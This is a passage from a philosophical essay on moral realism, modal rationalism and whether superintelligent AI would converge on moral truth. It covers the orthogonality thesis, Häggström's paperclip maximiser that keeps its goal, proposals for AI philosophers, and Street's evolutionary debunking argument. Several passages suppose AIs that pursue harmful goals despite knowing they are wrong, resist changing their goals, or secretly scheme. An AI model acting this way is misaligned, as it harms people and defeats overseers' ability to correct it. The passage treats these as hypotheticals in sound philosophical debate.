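His best example would be one in between, such as the fact that nothing can be red and green all over. Hardly anyone disputes this, but it is less trivial than the fact about bachelors. The wrongness of torturing children for fun seems just as clear.

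In the comments on the post, Richard Chappell objected to the argument. He held that intelligence is roughly procedural rationality, which does not guarantee substantive rationality, so non-naturalist moral realism does not imply that intelligent agents are likely to converge on the moral truth. Adelstein replied that procedural rationality sounded to him like instrumental rationality, which is skill at achieving one's goals, and that he expected a superintelligent machine to be rational in general. He then asked whether Chappell thought an arbitrarily smart agent could be ignorant of the modal facts.

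Chappell replied that it depends on whether procedural rationality is enough for modal knowledge. It might be enough if false modal views are ultimately incoherent, because an agent that dropped all its incoherent beliefs would then drop its false modal ones too. But false moral views, he added, "certainly don't seem incoherent".

Adelstein's description of procedural rationality is too narrow, because an agent can be consistent and attentive to evidence whatever its goals are. Fogal and Worsnip also defend a deep distinction between being coherent and being reasonable, so Chappell's distinction is not ad hoc.

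The colour case makes Chappell's condition harder to assess. If an agent needs some insight beyond pure logic to see that nothing can be red and green all over, then procedural rationality may not be enough for modal knowledge either. Modal and moral facts would then be alike in this respect, but this would not help Adelstein. He needs to show that any sufficiently intelligent agent could know both kinds of fact, and a machine with perfect logic might know neither.

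### Knowing what is right and doing it

Even if the machine could find out the moral facts, it might not try to, and if it did find them out, it might not act on them. Caesar can know that he ought to stay in the palace and still leave. The orthogonality thesis is about what agents want, so it is consistent with a machine that knows it is wrong to turn people into paperclips and does it anyway. To refute the thesis, Adelstein needs the further premise that an intelligent agent that knows what is right will make it its goal.

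Moral internalists hold that people who judge an act to be wrong necessarily have some motivation not to do it, at least if they are rational. Externalists hold that a person can make that judgement and have no such motivation.

Vincent Müller and Cannon pointed out that a superintelligent machine would by definition outdo us in nearly every domain, which must include ethics. They suggested that it would therefore work out that killing everyone is wrong and change its goals. In reply, Häggström imagines a machine whose only goal is to win at Go. It could easily work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, but it would have no reason to care.

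Häggström allows that the machine might behave differently if the Ten Commandments were the objectively true morality. But any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to learn what the true morality was, and internalism would have to be true in a form strong enough to make the agent obey it. He calls the combination of moral realism and these two conditions the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds, though he thinks it might. Adelstein's analogy with modal facts supports at most the claim that such an agent could learn the true morality.

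Häggström also gives a reason to expect a machine to keep its goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. To compare the two goals it needs a standard, and the standard it has is the number of paperclips. By that standard, changing its goal is usually a mistake. (There are exceptions. A more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless it switched, and promise a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did.)

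The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why such an intelligent machine could not outgrow its interest in paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its real goal must have been something else all along, such as making paperclips until it found something worthier to do. He later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular. It assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which is false if the Tall Order is true.

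A forum post called *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* argues that the connection between knowledge and action can be looser. According to the post, intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs, including true moral beliefs if there are moral truths. Since believing that something is wrong is a good reason and motive not to do it, the post concludes that superintelligent agents are likely to be moral. A footnote adds that other motives could outweigh this one, so even a perfectly rational and intelligent agent might not be moral.

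This version of internalism is easier to believe, but anyone who accepts it grants most of what Bostrom needs. Bostrom argued that an agent of any intelligence can do anything if it has a strong enough standing desire to do it. A machine might feel some reluctance to turn people into paperclips and still want the paperclips more.

Adelstein replies to Bostrom that engineers cannot write desires directly into an AI, and that if they learned to, it would be much easier to give it good ones. This is true, but training can leave a machine with a very strong desire that nobody wrote into it. He also replies that anyone who experienced pleasure would realise that it was more worth bringing about than paperclips. He adds that people often fail to do what they know is best because their wills are weak, and that a fully rational AI would not have this problem. That is true by definition if "fully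 rational" means always doing what one has most reason to do, but it does not show that a superintelligent machine must be fully rational in that sense, and neither does the machine's knowledge of calculus.

One of the forum post's readers also noticed a gap in the argument that comes before the question of motivation. Someone can believe that an objectively privileged system of rules forbids an act without believing that the act is wrong, just as an atheist can know exactly what a religion forbids. The machine might know moral truths only in this detached way, and internalists would then have no reason to expect it to act on them.

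The thesis also comes in stronger and weaker forms. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* states that arbitrarily intelligent agents with any kind of goal can exist. For paperclips, this is true if a single intelligent paperclip maximiser is possible, even if nearly every other intelligent agent would be kind. The forum post accepts that its argument does not work against the weakest version of the claim. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* (2022) criticises people for defending the claim that hostile AI is possible and then acting as though they had shown it is likely. Adelstein's argument is stronger if we read it as a claim about likelihood. He says the question is whether a machine that became brilliant would go on wanting paperclips, not whether we can imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser.

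Stuart Armstrong argued that this sort of convergence on good goals is unlikely too. In *General purpose intelligence*, he points out that designers with bad aims would try to stop their machine's goals from drifting, so convergence would have to happen despite their efforts. This is a good reason to doubt that it would happen by accident, but it is less effective against a convinced internalist, who can say that the designers are attempting something impossible. A designer might also fail to build a brilliant mathematician that sincerely believed that 7 + 5 = 13.

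Häggström, who credits the idea to Armstrong, suggests thinking of an agent's goals as moving through a space of possible goals as it reflects. They could come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but in only one place if the Tall Order is true. An intermediate view is that there might be several resting places, and an agent's starting point might determine which one it reached. The AI researcher known as davidad takes a similar view in Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, where he says that "every good AI is good in the same way" but that each rogue AI is rogue in its own way. He has become more optimistic about AI partly because he is a moral realist, but he still expects some AIs to go rogue.

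### Could AI become good at philosophy?

In 2026, while a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, Adelstein made a more detailed case in *Can AI do philosophy?*, again writing as Bentham's Bulldog. Forethought's newsletter published it as a personal guest post, so it develops his own view and is not independent support for it. He estimates a probability of about 60 per cent that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

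This time he compares AIs with human beings rather than moral facts with modal ones. People know many things that nobody can check. He knows, for example, that a leprechaun did not appear in his bedroom two minutes ago and then vanish. He thinks people also know some difficult philosophical truths, although evolution shaped us to reproduce and not to do philosophy. If we came to know such truths by accident, AIs should be able to do better, since their developers can aim for that knowledge.

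But the leprechaun example may support Chappell. We rule out the leprechaun because we expect the world to keep behaving as it has, and Chappell counts this expectation among the starting points that an agent needs besides good reasoning. AIs may well share it, because they learn from what people have written. Adelstein himself expects them to pick up many human intuitions this way, including the intuition that pointless agony is bad. If so, an AI might know a good deal about morality, but it would owe that knowledge partly to us and not just to its intelligence.

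Adelstein now takes this possibility seriously. He writes that reasoning might only make an agent's beliefs more coherent, so an agent with the wrong starting points might remain in error. He does not find it obvious that a superintelligent machine would also be superb at philosophy.

He also considers an AI that has no experiences, and so might not see what is bad about pain. In 2023 he suggested that it would try to become conscious, much as we would try to experience "shmeasure" if many aliens told us how good it was. That assumes the AI already wants what is good. More recently he has suggested that the AI could mirror the judgements of thoughtful people, or that we could build conscious AIs to think about ethics. An AI that mirrored our judgements might give the right answers, but it would be relying on our insight.

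One of Adelstein's proposals for building better philosophers is to have human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with them. The best AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on. This works only if each generation can recognise better philosophy than it can produce. Adelstein thinks people can generally do this, since it is easier to recognise a great philosopher than to write as well as one. But a reader of the Forethought newsletter said this was not at all obvious, and Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for Forethought's podcast, also doubted that the method would work well enough. Adelstein admits that the ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian might be equally good philosophers, in which case we could not tell which of them was right by grading their reasoning.

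The other main proposal, from Carl Shulman, is to train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways, with some relying more on intuition, for example, and others more on simplicity. Developers would test them on questions whose answers people can check, such as forecasts and math problems, and then trust the best performers on questions that nobody can check. This is close to premise 4 of the 2023 argument, because it assumes that success with one kind of fact carries over to another. Adelstein accepts that it might not. The best way to reason about physics may be to look for the simplest theory that fits the data, while ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions.

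He also suggests trusting AIs on questions where different models reach the same answer. Agreement would be impressive if the models had reached it independently. But models that learned from the same human writing could agree because of what they had read, and would then share our mistakes.

Adelstein no longer relies on intelligence to make an AI care about morality. In an essay of June 2026 he argues that people should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions, but only after checking that they are not secretly scheming and that they are genuinely interested in finding the moral truth. (Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, lists several other conditions, including a good record on less important decisions.)

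Carlsmith similarly distinguishes capability from disposition. He expects advanced AIs to become capable of the kind of philosophy people would endorse on reflection, and thinks getting them to do it is the harder problem. He does not assume that this kind of philosophy is objectively correct. He suggests that all rational beings might converge on similar methods in mathematics, but that teaching an AI ethics may be more like raising someone in a particular culture.

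Part of Adelstein's optimism comes from thinking that philosophy is mostly a priori, so AIs could make progress quickly without waiting for experiments. One Forethought reader objected that we usually learn from experience whether a claim is true, even when nobody can check it directly. For example, nobody can see stars after they leave the observable universe, but we are confident that they still exist because of physics, which rests on a great many observations. The reader thinks the same is true of ethics, but gives no example of an observation that would help settle a moral question.

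## Whether moral truths can be derived by reasoning alone

If no observation would help to settle a moral question, people who know that something is wrong must know it at least partly by reasoning. Adelstein used our knowledge of what is possible and necessary as a model for this. But if strong modal rationalism is true, two beliefs common among moral realists cannot both be right. The first is that basic moral principles hold in every possible world. The second is that someone could know all the natural facts, reason without a mistake and still not have to accept those principles.

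### No moral difference without a natural difference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the example of a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. Hold fixed how much the manager stole, how much the client trusted the bank and everything that happened afterwards. It seems that there could not be a second act exactly like this one except that it was right. Philosophers generalise from such cases and say that the moral supervenes on the natural, meaning that there can be no moral difference between two possible acts or situations without a natural difference. "Natural" here covers everything that is not itself moral, including people's experiences and intentions. (It is hard to define the term precisely, because a god's wishes might make a moral difference and are not natural in the usual sense.)

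The supervenience thesis has a weak and a strong form. Weak supervenience requires only that acts in the same world be morally alike if they are naturally alike. It allows the right acts in one world to be those that maximise happiness, while in a naturally identical world they are those that satisfy Kant's categorical imperative. Strong supervenience rules this out because it requires naturally identical acts to be morally alike even if they are in different worlds. Many philosophers accept the strong thesis, partly because, as Henry Sidgwick argued, we can accept that the physical world just happens to be one way rather than another, but not that right and wrong vary for no reason.

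Supervenience does not explain why moral and natural facts vary together, and G. E. Moore's open question argument makes an explanation harder to find. In 1903 Moore argued that nobody can define "good" in natural terms. If someone defines "good" as "pleasant", a person who understands both words can still sensibly ask whether a pleasant thing is good, whereas nobody who understands "bachelor" can sensibly ask whether a bachelor is unmarried.

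Moore's open question argument is not conclusive. A correct definition might be too complicated for competent speakers to recognise, and people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O. But another version of the argument does not depend on definitions. It seems that two people could know all the natural facts, understand all the words and reason flawlessly, yet disagree about whether it is bad to eat animals. If so, the natural facts do not a priori imply the moral ones.

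### How the conflict arises

Let N be a complete natural description of our world, including the statement that nothing has been left out, and avoiding words that work like "water". Chalmers hopes PQTI is enough for this purpose. Hunt (2020), in *Unscrutable Morality*, objects that Chalmers argues only that moral truths follow from all non-moral truths, a wider class that includes truths about social roles and people's intentions. N can include all of these. Suppose someone in our world tortured a prisoner just for fun, and let W be the truth that this was wrong.

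1. By strong supervenience, the torture was wrong in every world that fits N: □(N → W).
2. If the natural facts do not a priori imply the moral ones, reasoning cannot rule out N ∧ ¬W, so this combination is negatively conceivable.
3. By strong modal rationalism, whatever is negatively conceivable is possible: ◇(N ∧ ¬W).
4. Lines 1 and 3 contradict each other.

The same argument works for the principle that gratuitous torture is wrong. If the principle is necessary but reasoning cannot rule out its denial, then that denial is negatively conceivable but impossible.

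According to Chalmers, weak modal rationalism is not in the same danger. People who disagree about whether the torture is wrong seem to imagine the same scene, with the same cell, screams and laughter. There is therefore no separate situation that makes N ∧ ¬W true, so the combination is not positively conceivable.

Realists could try to treat "wrong" like "water". Perhaps "wrong" refers to whatever natural property actually guides our moral condemnation, and a person who conceives of N ∧ ¬W has misdescribed a world where a different property guides it. The non-moral facts would then reveal which property "wrong" refers to, so moral truths would be scrutable. But wrongness would be a natural property, which non-naturalists deny.

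### Moral principles as a priori truths

Some realists reject line 2 and say that reasoning does lead from N to W, even though no definition connects them. Moral rationalism, in this sense, is the view that we can know basic moral principles a priori. Ethical intuitionists think we know them by insight, much as we seem to know that nothing can be red and green all over.

Christopher Peacocke, who explained modal knowledge in terms of tacit principles of possibility, is also a moral rationalist. Williamson (2022), in *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge*, cites Peacocke for the view that we know a particular act was wrong by combining an observation that the act was of a certain kind with a priori knowledge that acts of that kind are wrong.

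Nick Zangwill tries to derive moral rationalism from the idea behind supervenience. Anyone who judges an act wrong must think it is wrong because of some other feature. Zangwill infers that we can find out which acts are wrong only by learning about their other features and applying principles, which we must know a priori. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a chess move also wins because of other features of the game together with the rules, which people learn from experience.

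Smithies, in *Moral Knowledge by Deduction*, defends moral rationalism without a special faculty of insight. In an example borrowed from Gilbert Harman, you see some teenagers torturing a cat just for fun. Smithies thinks you can deduce that they are doing something wrong from this premise alone, without first knowing any moral principle. You can then come to know a principle as follows:

1. Suppose that someone is torturing a cat just for fun.
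2. Deduce that they are doing something wrong.
3. Drop the supposition, and conclude that if someone tortures a cat just for fun, they are doing something wrong.

Because you only supposed the premise, your knowledge of the conclusion does not rest on observation.

Many moral principles have exceptions that nobody could list in full. Breaking a promise is usually wrong, but not if you have to break it to rescue a drowning toddler. Smithies replies that we often know indefinitely many things at once, as when someone looks around an office and knows that it contains no elephants, gorillas, waterfalls and so on. The principle about torture may not need this reply, since a person who tortures a cat to prevent something worse is not doing it just for fun.

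Step 2 is harder to defend. Smithies counts it as a deduction because nobody could torture a cat just for fun without doing wrong. But if that were enough, anyone could deduce the Riemann hypothesis from the fact that it is raining, because the hypothesis, proved in November 2026, is true in every possible world where it rains. Smithies also requires the deduction to be competent. An intuitionist may suspect that the competence needed here is just insight.

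If moral rationalism is true, a perfect reasoner with full natural information would know that gratuitous torture is wrong. She would need the information only to find out whether anyone had committed it. N ∧ ¬W would not be ideally conceivable, so there would be no conflict with modal rationalism. But "perfect" would have to mean more than consistent and attentive to evidence, because a reasoner could be both and never infer that gratuitous torture is wrong.

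### Moral functionalism

Frank Jackson tries to derive moral facts from natural ones by analysing moral concepts. Some concepts apply to whatever plays a certain role. In the encyclopedia's example, a candy machine is anything that takes in money and reliably gives out candy, whether it is made of metal or plastic.

Jackson's moral functionalism defines moral concepts by the roles that platitudes about morality give them. Some of these platitudes connect moral terms to each other (if something is good, it is not bad). Others connect moral judgement to motivation, or natural facts to moral ones, like the claim that pleasant experiences are to some extent good. Only the platitudes that would survive in a mature moral theory count, and "wrong" refers to whatever property fits the role they give it.

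If Jackson's analysis is right, it explains why the moral supervenes on the natural. Two machines that work in exactly the same way are either both candy machines or both not, and two acts with all the same natural properties would likewise have the same moral properties. Jackson can also answer Moore, because an analysis this long could be correct without being obvious to everyone who uses the word.

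A mature moral theory would presumably condemn torturing people for fun. A perfect reasoner who fully understood "wrong" and knew the natural facts could therefore work out, without any special insight, that such torture is wrong.

Another society might have a different mature theory from ours. Suppose its members use "wrong" to condemn acts and feel guilty about doing what they call wrong, but after as much reflection as we could ever manage, they still see nothing wrong with torturing prisoners for entertainment. We would say that they disagree with us about torture. But if their platitudes give "wrong" a different role, the word picks out a different property in their language, and they may be speaking the truth when they say that torture isn't "wrong". A perfect reasoner from each society could then accept everything the other said, which is hard to believe about a dispute over torture.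 The problem would disappear if every society's mature theory were the same, but analyzing our own concepts gives us no reason to expect that.

Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau, who are not naturalists, also think that some substantive moral claims are conceptual truths. A plausible example is the claim that gratuitous torture is wrong. But they do not say that every necessary moral truth is conceptual, so their view does not remove the conflict for harder questions, such as whether a kind motive can justify a lie.

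### Truths that no one could derive

Realists can instead accept line 2 and reject line 3. Moral principles would then be strong necessities, true in every possible world even though their denials are ideally conceivable. In a draft chapter quoted in *Getting Moral Truths from Non-Moral Truths* (2010), Chalmers describes a hardline version, on which nobody could know the moral truths even with complete non-moral knowledge and ideal reflection. These would include the truth that gratuitous torture is wrong.

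Chalmers finds the view unattractive. He thinks the best reason for being a moral realist is "our apparent knowledge of moral truths", so a realist who denies that we have such knowledge gives up that reason. This is a strong objection to the hardline version, but a realist can be less extreme. Chappell, for example, thinks that people who start from the right assumptions can know moral truths. Chalmers could reply that having the right assumptions is part of reasoning ideally, which would make the truths scrutable. The disagreement would then be mostly about the meaning of "ideal reasoning".

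Hunt raises a similar objection to theories on which people need certain emotions to appreciate moral truths. On these theories, an ideal reasoner would need "a big heart as well as a big brain", but he argues that no individual could have all the emotions required. Nobody can feel jovial and reverent at once, and a person who always reacted to cruelty with the proper horror would never learn what someone learns by repenting of having enjoyed it. He thinks having the emotions at different times raises a similar problem.

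If Hunt is right, no one could know every moral truth. But scrutability requires only that each truth could be derived by some possible reasoner, and different reasoners could derive different truths. Feeling horror may be enough for someone to know that gratuitous torture is wrong.

### Moral claims that are neither true nor false

Yablo used the conflict to argue against Chalmers. Suppose neither "if N, then W" nor "if N, then not W" is a priori. Strong modal rationalism then seems to imply that the torture was wrong in one world that fits N and not wrong in another, which Yablo thinks is incorrect.

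Chalmers answers that someone who thinks neither conditional is a priori and rejects inscrutable moral truths should probably say that moral claims are indeterminate, meaning neither true nor false. Plausibly, we could also know this a priori. We could then rule out by reasoning that N holds and the torture was determinately wrong, and also that N holds and it was determinately not wrong. Neither combination would be negatively conceivable in the sense Chalmers uses for indeterminate statements, so modal rationalism would not imply that either is possible.

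In the draft chapter, he gives a reason to take this view seriously. If ideal reasoners who agreed on all the non-moral facts could still disagree about morality, he thinks it would be natural to conclude that none of them was right. He also considers relativism, on which a moral claim is true by the standard of whoever makes or assesses it. The non-moral truths will also imply the claim by that standard, so relativism does not threaten scrutability either.

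If moral claims are indeterminate, the perfect reasoner would know that there is no fact about whether gratuitous torture is wrong. Most people will find this hard to believe, and moral realists cannot accept it. Indeterminacy is more plausible for disputed questions, such as whether it is wrong to kill one person to save five. Someone could hold that the perfect reasoner would know both that torture is wrong and that some harder questions have no answer. But they would still need an account like Peacocke's or Jackson's to explain how she knows that torture is wrong.

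### Normative necessity

The philosopher Kit Fine rejects line 1. Schwarz, in *Fine's Harmless Modal Pluralism*, quotes Fine's conclusion that necessity has three sources: the identity of things, the natural order and the normative order. Gold must have atomic number 79 because of what gold is. A spaceship cannot overtake a beam of light because of the laws of nature, but those laws could have been different. Fine suggests that gratuitous torture must be wrong because of the normative order, and that in the widest sense this too could have been different.

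Gideon Rosen developed the idea. In *What is normative necessity*, he proposes that a statement is normatively necessary if it would have been true however the non-normative facts had been:

p is normatively necessary ⟺ for every non-normative q, (q □→ p)

This resembles Hill's account of necessity, except that we consider only non-normative changes. For example, it is wrong to kick dogs for fun. But Rosen points out that dogs might have had shells like armadillos and not minded being kicked, and then it would not have been wrong. So the principle that kicking dogs for fun is wrong is not normatively necessary. The principle about gratuitous torture seems to pass the test, because someone who doesn't mind what is happening is not being tortured.

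*What is a Moral Law?* (2017) explores accounts on which moral laws are true generalisations that hold with normative necessity. On such a view, a particular act is wrong because of its natural features together with a moral law.

Rosen argues from non-naturalism and from Fine's view that metaphysical necessities come from the essences of things. On Fine's view, if torture were wrong in every possible world, the essence of torture or of wrongness would have to guarantee it. Non-naturalists deny that wrongness can be defined in natural terms, and Rosen concludes that they should not expect any essence to provide this guarantee. In *Scanlon's modal metaphysics*, Rosen (2020) argues that T. M. Scanlon, who had suggested that pure normative principles are metaphysically necessary, should accept that some are contingent.

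Anandi Hattiangadi reaches a similar conclusion from conceivability. Utilitarian and Kantian principles both seem conceivable, so there is reason to think that each could hold in a world otherwise like ours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with forgetting the atomic number of plutonium. Someone who has forgotten it can conceive of its being 100 or 110, but should not conclude that some possible plutonium atoms have 100 protons and others 110. This comparison counts against Hattiangadi's argument only if people who conceive of rival moral principles are also missing something. The forgetful person is missing a fact of chemistry, but non-naturalists do not think that any further natural fact would settle which moral principle is true. They would have to say that better reasoning would settle it.

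If Fine and Rosen are right, N ∧ ¬W is both conceivable and possible, so it does not threaten modal rationalism. But a perfect reasoner could not derive W from N, because N is also true in worlds with different moral laws. She could derive W if we added the moral laws to the description of the world, but then we would have told her that gratuitous torture is wrong.

An agent who could not derive moral truths from the natural facts might still know them in some other way. Rosen argues that worlds with different moral laws are more remote from ours than any world that differs only in its natural facts. The agent's moral beliefs could therefore be reliable without such a derivation.

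James Dreier objects that Rosen's view makes morality too much a matter of luck, since a parent's love for a child might have been evil without being any different in itself. Rosen can reply that we should not trust our judgements about such distant possibilities, and that they may seem impossible only because they are normatively impossible. *Robust ethical realism, necessary truths and the miracle of morality* raises a related worry. It is contingent that any persons exist, and on Rosen's view it is also contingent that persons are especially valuable, so it looks like a remarkable coincidence that our world has both persons and the law that makes them matter.

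Väyrynen, in *Against Moral Contingentism*, asks why contingent moral laws should have any authority over us. Suppose our moral law forbids pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others. Wayne is like one of us in every natural respect, but in his world the moral law is utilitarian and he ought to push the man. The only relevant difference is which world each person happens to be in, and this seems no better a basis for moral authority than a lottery.

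Väyrynen adds that the usual arguments about pushing the man include nothing about which world he is in, so they seem equally good in both. Wayne and his counterpart could therefore reach the same conclusion from the same arguments, and one of them would be wrong. Neither could work out which one by reasoning from the natural facts.

### Recognising that something is wrong

Williamson thinks it is a mistake to look for a priori principles that lead from natural facts to moral ones. Suppose you learn from the news that someone poisoned Alex, and you judge that this was wrong. On the account for which he cites Peacocke, you rely on a principle of the form "whatever is D is wrong", where D describes the poisoning in non-moral terms. But you are probably surer that it was wrong to poison Alex than of any such principle. If D is simple enough for you to have in mind, the principle will have exceptions.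 For example, it would not have been wrong to poison Hitler in 1939.

Williamson also asks how you would know the principle. The most basic way is to suppose that some unspecified act is D and judge, under that supposition, whether it is wrong. This takes the same ability as judging the poisoning of Alex directly. You might derive the principle from a more basic one, but then you would have to explain how you know that one.

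He calls this ability a recognitional capacity, and compares it with our ability to recognise plants and furniture or to tell whether someone is being rude. People judge that a poisoning was premeditated without explicit steps, and nobody suspects them of using a mysterious faculty. He concludes that if there are moral truths, our knowledge of them needs no special source. A morally competent person can see that a kicking was wrong, much as an expert boxer can see that his opponent is tiring.

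Smithies and Williamson agree that people can judge particular cases without first knowing a principle, and that they use the same ability to judge real and imagined cases. Smithies says that someone who imagines a case of gratuitous torture and concludes that such acts are wrong has a priori knowledge. Williamson attaches less importance to the label "a priori" because, as with modal knowledge, experience may have trained the ability used to make the judgment.

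His argument assumes that there are moral truths, so it gives no reason to reject the view that moral claims are indeterminate. But if there are such truths, a perfect reasoner with full natural information would know that gratuitous torture is wrong only if she could recognise wrongness. She might lack that ability, since neither the information nor her skill in logic would provide it, and many people who can recognise wrongness reason badly.

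## Causally inert facts and the reliability of beliefs about them

On Williamson's view, a morally competent person sees that a kicking was wrong much as a boxer sees that his opponent is tiring. But the opponent's tiredness slows his feet and lowers his guard, and the boxer notices these effects. Non-naturalists usually hold that wrongness is causally inert, meaning that it has no effects. If they are right, it plays no part in causing anyone to believe that the kicking was wrong. It is then hard to see how moral beliefs could be true except by luck.

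Realists often reply by comparing moral facts with modal ones. We know that nothing *can* be red and green all over, even though that fact doesn't seem to cause anything either. So causal inertness alone cannot put a fact beyond our knowledge. How far this reply helps depends on how we know modal facts, since the explanation may not apply to right and wrong.

### Benacerraf's problem

The worry about inert facts comes from the philosophy of mathematics. Benacerraf (1973), in *Mathematical Truth*, compared the claim that at least three large cities are older than New York with the claim that at least three perfect numbers are greater than 17. (A perfect number is the sum of its smaller divisors, as 28 = 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 14.) The claims seem to have the same form, so if the first is true because certain cities stand in a certain relation to New York, the second should be true because certain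 numbers stand in a certain relation to 17. Benacerraf wanted a theory of truth to treat the two claims alike and to fit a reasonable account of how people know things. He thought almost every existing theory achieved one at the expense of the other.

Paul Benacerraf's problem about mathematical knowledge came from his causal account of knowledge. On that account, if Hermione knows that the black thing in her hand is a truffle, the fact that it is a truffle must help to explain why she believes it. Numbers, as people usually think of them, have no location and cause nothing, so they can't help to explain anyone's beliefs. Some philosophers respond that a mathematical statement is true if and only if it follows from certain axioms. That makes mathematical knowledge easy to understand, because people can check proofs, but it doesn't explain why provability should amount to truth.

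Gödel kept the ordinary view of mathematical objects and held that we have something like a perception of sets, since the axioms "force themselves upon us as being true". Benacerraf replied that science can at least begin to explain how our senses connect us with physical things, but Gödel had not explained how intuition connects us with sets.

Few philosophers now accept the causal account. Clarke-Doane (2016), in *What Is the Benacerraf Problem?*, points out that it doesn't seem to fit our knowledge of general truths, and that Alvin Goldman, who originated it, meant it only for empirical knowledge. Hartry Field therefore restated the problem without it. He grants that our mathematical beliefs are true and that we have some reason to hold them, but asks why they match the facts so well. He argues that if this match seems impossible to explain even in principle, that weakens our reasons for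 the beliefs.

Biologists can explain why eyesight is reliable by describing how eyes work and how they evolved. This explanation would not convince a sceptic about eyesight, because biologists used their eyes to find it. Field would accept the same sort of explanation for the reliability of mathematical beliefs, but he objects that we seem to lack even that.

Field's version of the question arises for any facts that neither depend on us nor affect us, whether or not they involve strange objects like numbers. Christopher Peacocke raised the question for modality. As Mallozzi and colleagues describe it, his integration challenge is to explain how we know modal statements in a way that fits our account of what makes them true.

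Robert Nozick's reliability challenge is more specific. He held that our modal beliefs are justified only if we form them with reliable faculties and evolution best explains why we have those faculties, and he doubted that evolution would have given us any insight into necessity. The Cautious Man counts eggs as well as anyone, although he never says that 7 + 5 *must* be 12, so an ancestor who believed that it must be would have gathered no more eggs than one who believed only that it always is.

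### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Evolution seems to explain many of our moral beliefs, and Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that this is a problem for realists. Most people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and have reason to return favours and to stay alive. Creatures with the opposite values would have endangered themselves and attacked their young, so they would have left few descendants.

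Street thinks natural selection shaped our moral judgements indirectly, by shaping simpler tendencies like a chimpanzee's inclination to help those who have groomed it. If we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, our considered views about killing children would probably be different too.

Realists must say whether these evolutionary pressures had anything to do with the moral truth. If they say no, our values could match that truth only by chance, just as someone who set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides steer the boat would arrive only by chance. People do reflect on their values, but Street argues that they can test some of them only against others. If most were mistaken to begin with, people would mostly be checking mistaken values against other mistaken values.

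Realists could say instead that our ancestors survived partly because they could grasp moral truths. This is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks there is a better one. The belief that we should return favours may have spread because it made people return favours, which helped them to have more descendants. On this account, the belief works like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. The account is simpler because it holds whether or not the belief is true. Non-naturalists who think moral facts have no effects can hardly appeal to the realist hypothesis anyway.

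Chappell points out that the problem doesn't depend on evolution. If evolution did not cause our moral beliefs, then some other natural cause did, such as culture, and the moral facts played no part in that either. Derek Parfit argued at length that evolution doesn't explain our normative beliefs, but the apparent coincidence would remain even if he were right.

The size of the coincidence depends on what else we might have believed. Street has in mind the huge range of evaluative judgements that are logically possible. Hopster (2019) argues that her challenge depends crucially on which judgements we think we could have endorsed, and that it may succeed only against particular versions of realism. If we count only values that an intelligent social species could live by, for example, it is less surprising that we think cruelty is bad.

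### The normative lottery

In another paper, Street compares the realist to a woman who insists she has won the New York Lottery when her only reason is that she entered it. There are countless coherent systems of values, and different causes could have led us to different ones. According to realists, most of these systems are false. Street concludes that if realism is true, ours is probably false too.

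Chappell replies that the lottery player should give every ticket the same chance because she knows that a random draw picks the winner, but no random draw settled whether pain is bad. He thinks it is overwhelmingly more likely that pain is bad than that it is good, and the lottery comparison gives him no reason to treat the two as equally likely. We can judge how likely a moral claim is only by using our moral judgement.

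He seems to be right about the odds. Being able to list rival systems does not make them equally probable, and if it did, we would have to give up much more than our moral beliefs. Chappell describes a "counter-inductivist" who takes every past sunrise as evidence that the sun will not rise tomorrow. We cannot refute this person without relying on induction, but hardly anyone becomes less confident about the sunrise as a result.

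His reply does not answer Field's question. Chappell can say that evolution made us social and sympathetic, that sympathy is good, and that evolution therefore led us to roughly correct moral beliefs. Street objects that this asserts that our beliefs match the truth without explaining why they do. Chappell admits that the explanation relies on the beliefs it is meant to support, but biologists also rely on what they see when they explain why eyesight is reliable.

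The biologists' investigation, however, could have shown that eyesight was unreliable, and in some respects it did, since people used their eyes to discover the blind spot. But people who use their basic values to assess how they acquired those values will tend to approve of them, whatever they are. Aliens who thought pain was good would conclude by the same method that their history had led them toward the correct values.

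Chappell answers that it matters what kind of luck we have had. In his blog post *moral lottery* (2011), he mentions people who narrowly avoided being raised by a cult of counter-inductivists. They are lucky to reason well, but their conclusions are not lucky guesses. In the same way, he thinks, we may be lucky to have minds suited to moral truth without being lucky each time we get a moral question right.

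In the comments on the post, a reader asked whether any story about the origins of our moral beliefs could undermine them on this view. Chappell allowed only trivial exceptions, such as learning that an omniscient demon had designed us to believe moral falsehoods. The reader then suggested that our sense of beauty may have evolved only because it was useful for people to agree about what was beautiful. That looks like a reason to doubt that it detects real beauty, even before we consider any particular object. Chappell denied that such an origin would count against realism about beauty. His position is consistent, but many people will think that discoveries about where our beliefs come from should matter more than he allows.

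### What planning and science need

Some modal beliefs are easier to explain. A woman who wants to cross a river has to know whether a log could bear her weight, and if she is wrong she may drown. Judging logs correctly helped her ancestors survive, and we cannot explain why without mentioning what the logs could bear. The fact that a log *could* hold her may be causally inert, but it depends on the strength of the wood, which affects whether the log breaks, and she has seen some logs break and others hold.

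A non-naturalist may say that moral facts are similar, because wrongness depends on things like suffering, and suffering has effects that we can see. But we also have to know that suffering makes an act wrong. Each time a log breaks or holds, we learn how the strength of wood is related to the weight it can bear. Carlsmith pointed out that we get no such feedback in ethics. Other people may punish a wrongdoer, but they punish what they *think* is wrong, whether or not it is.

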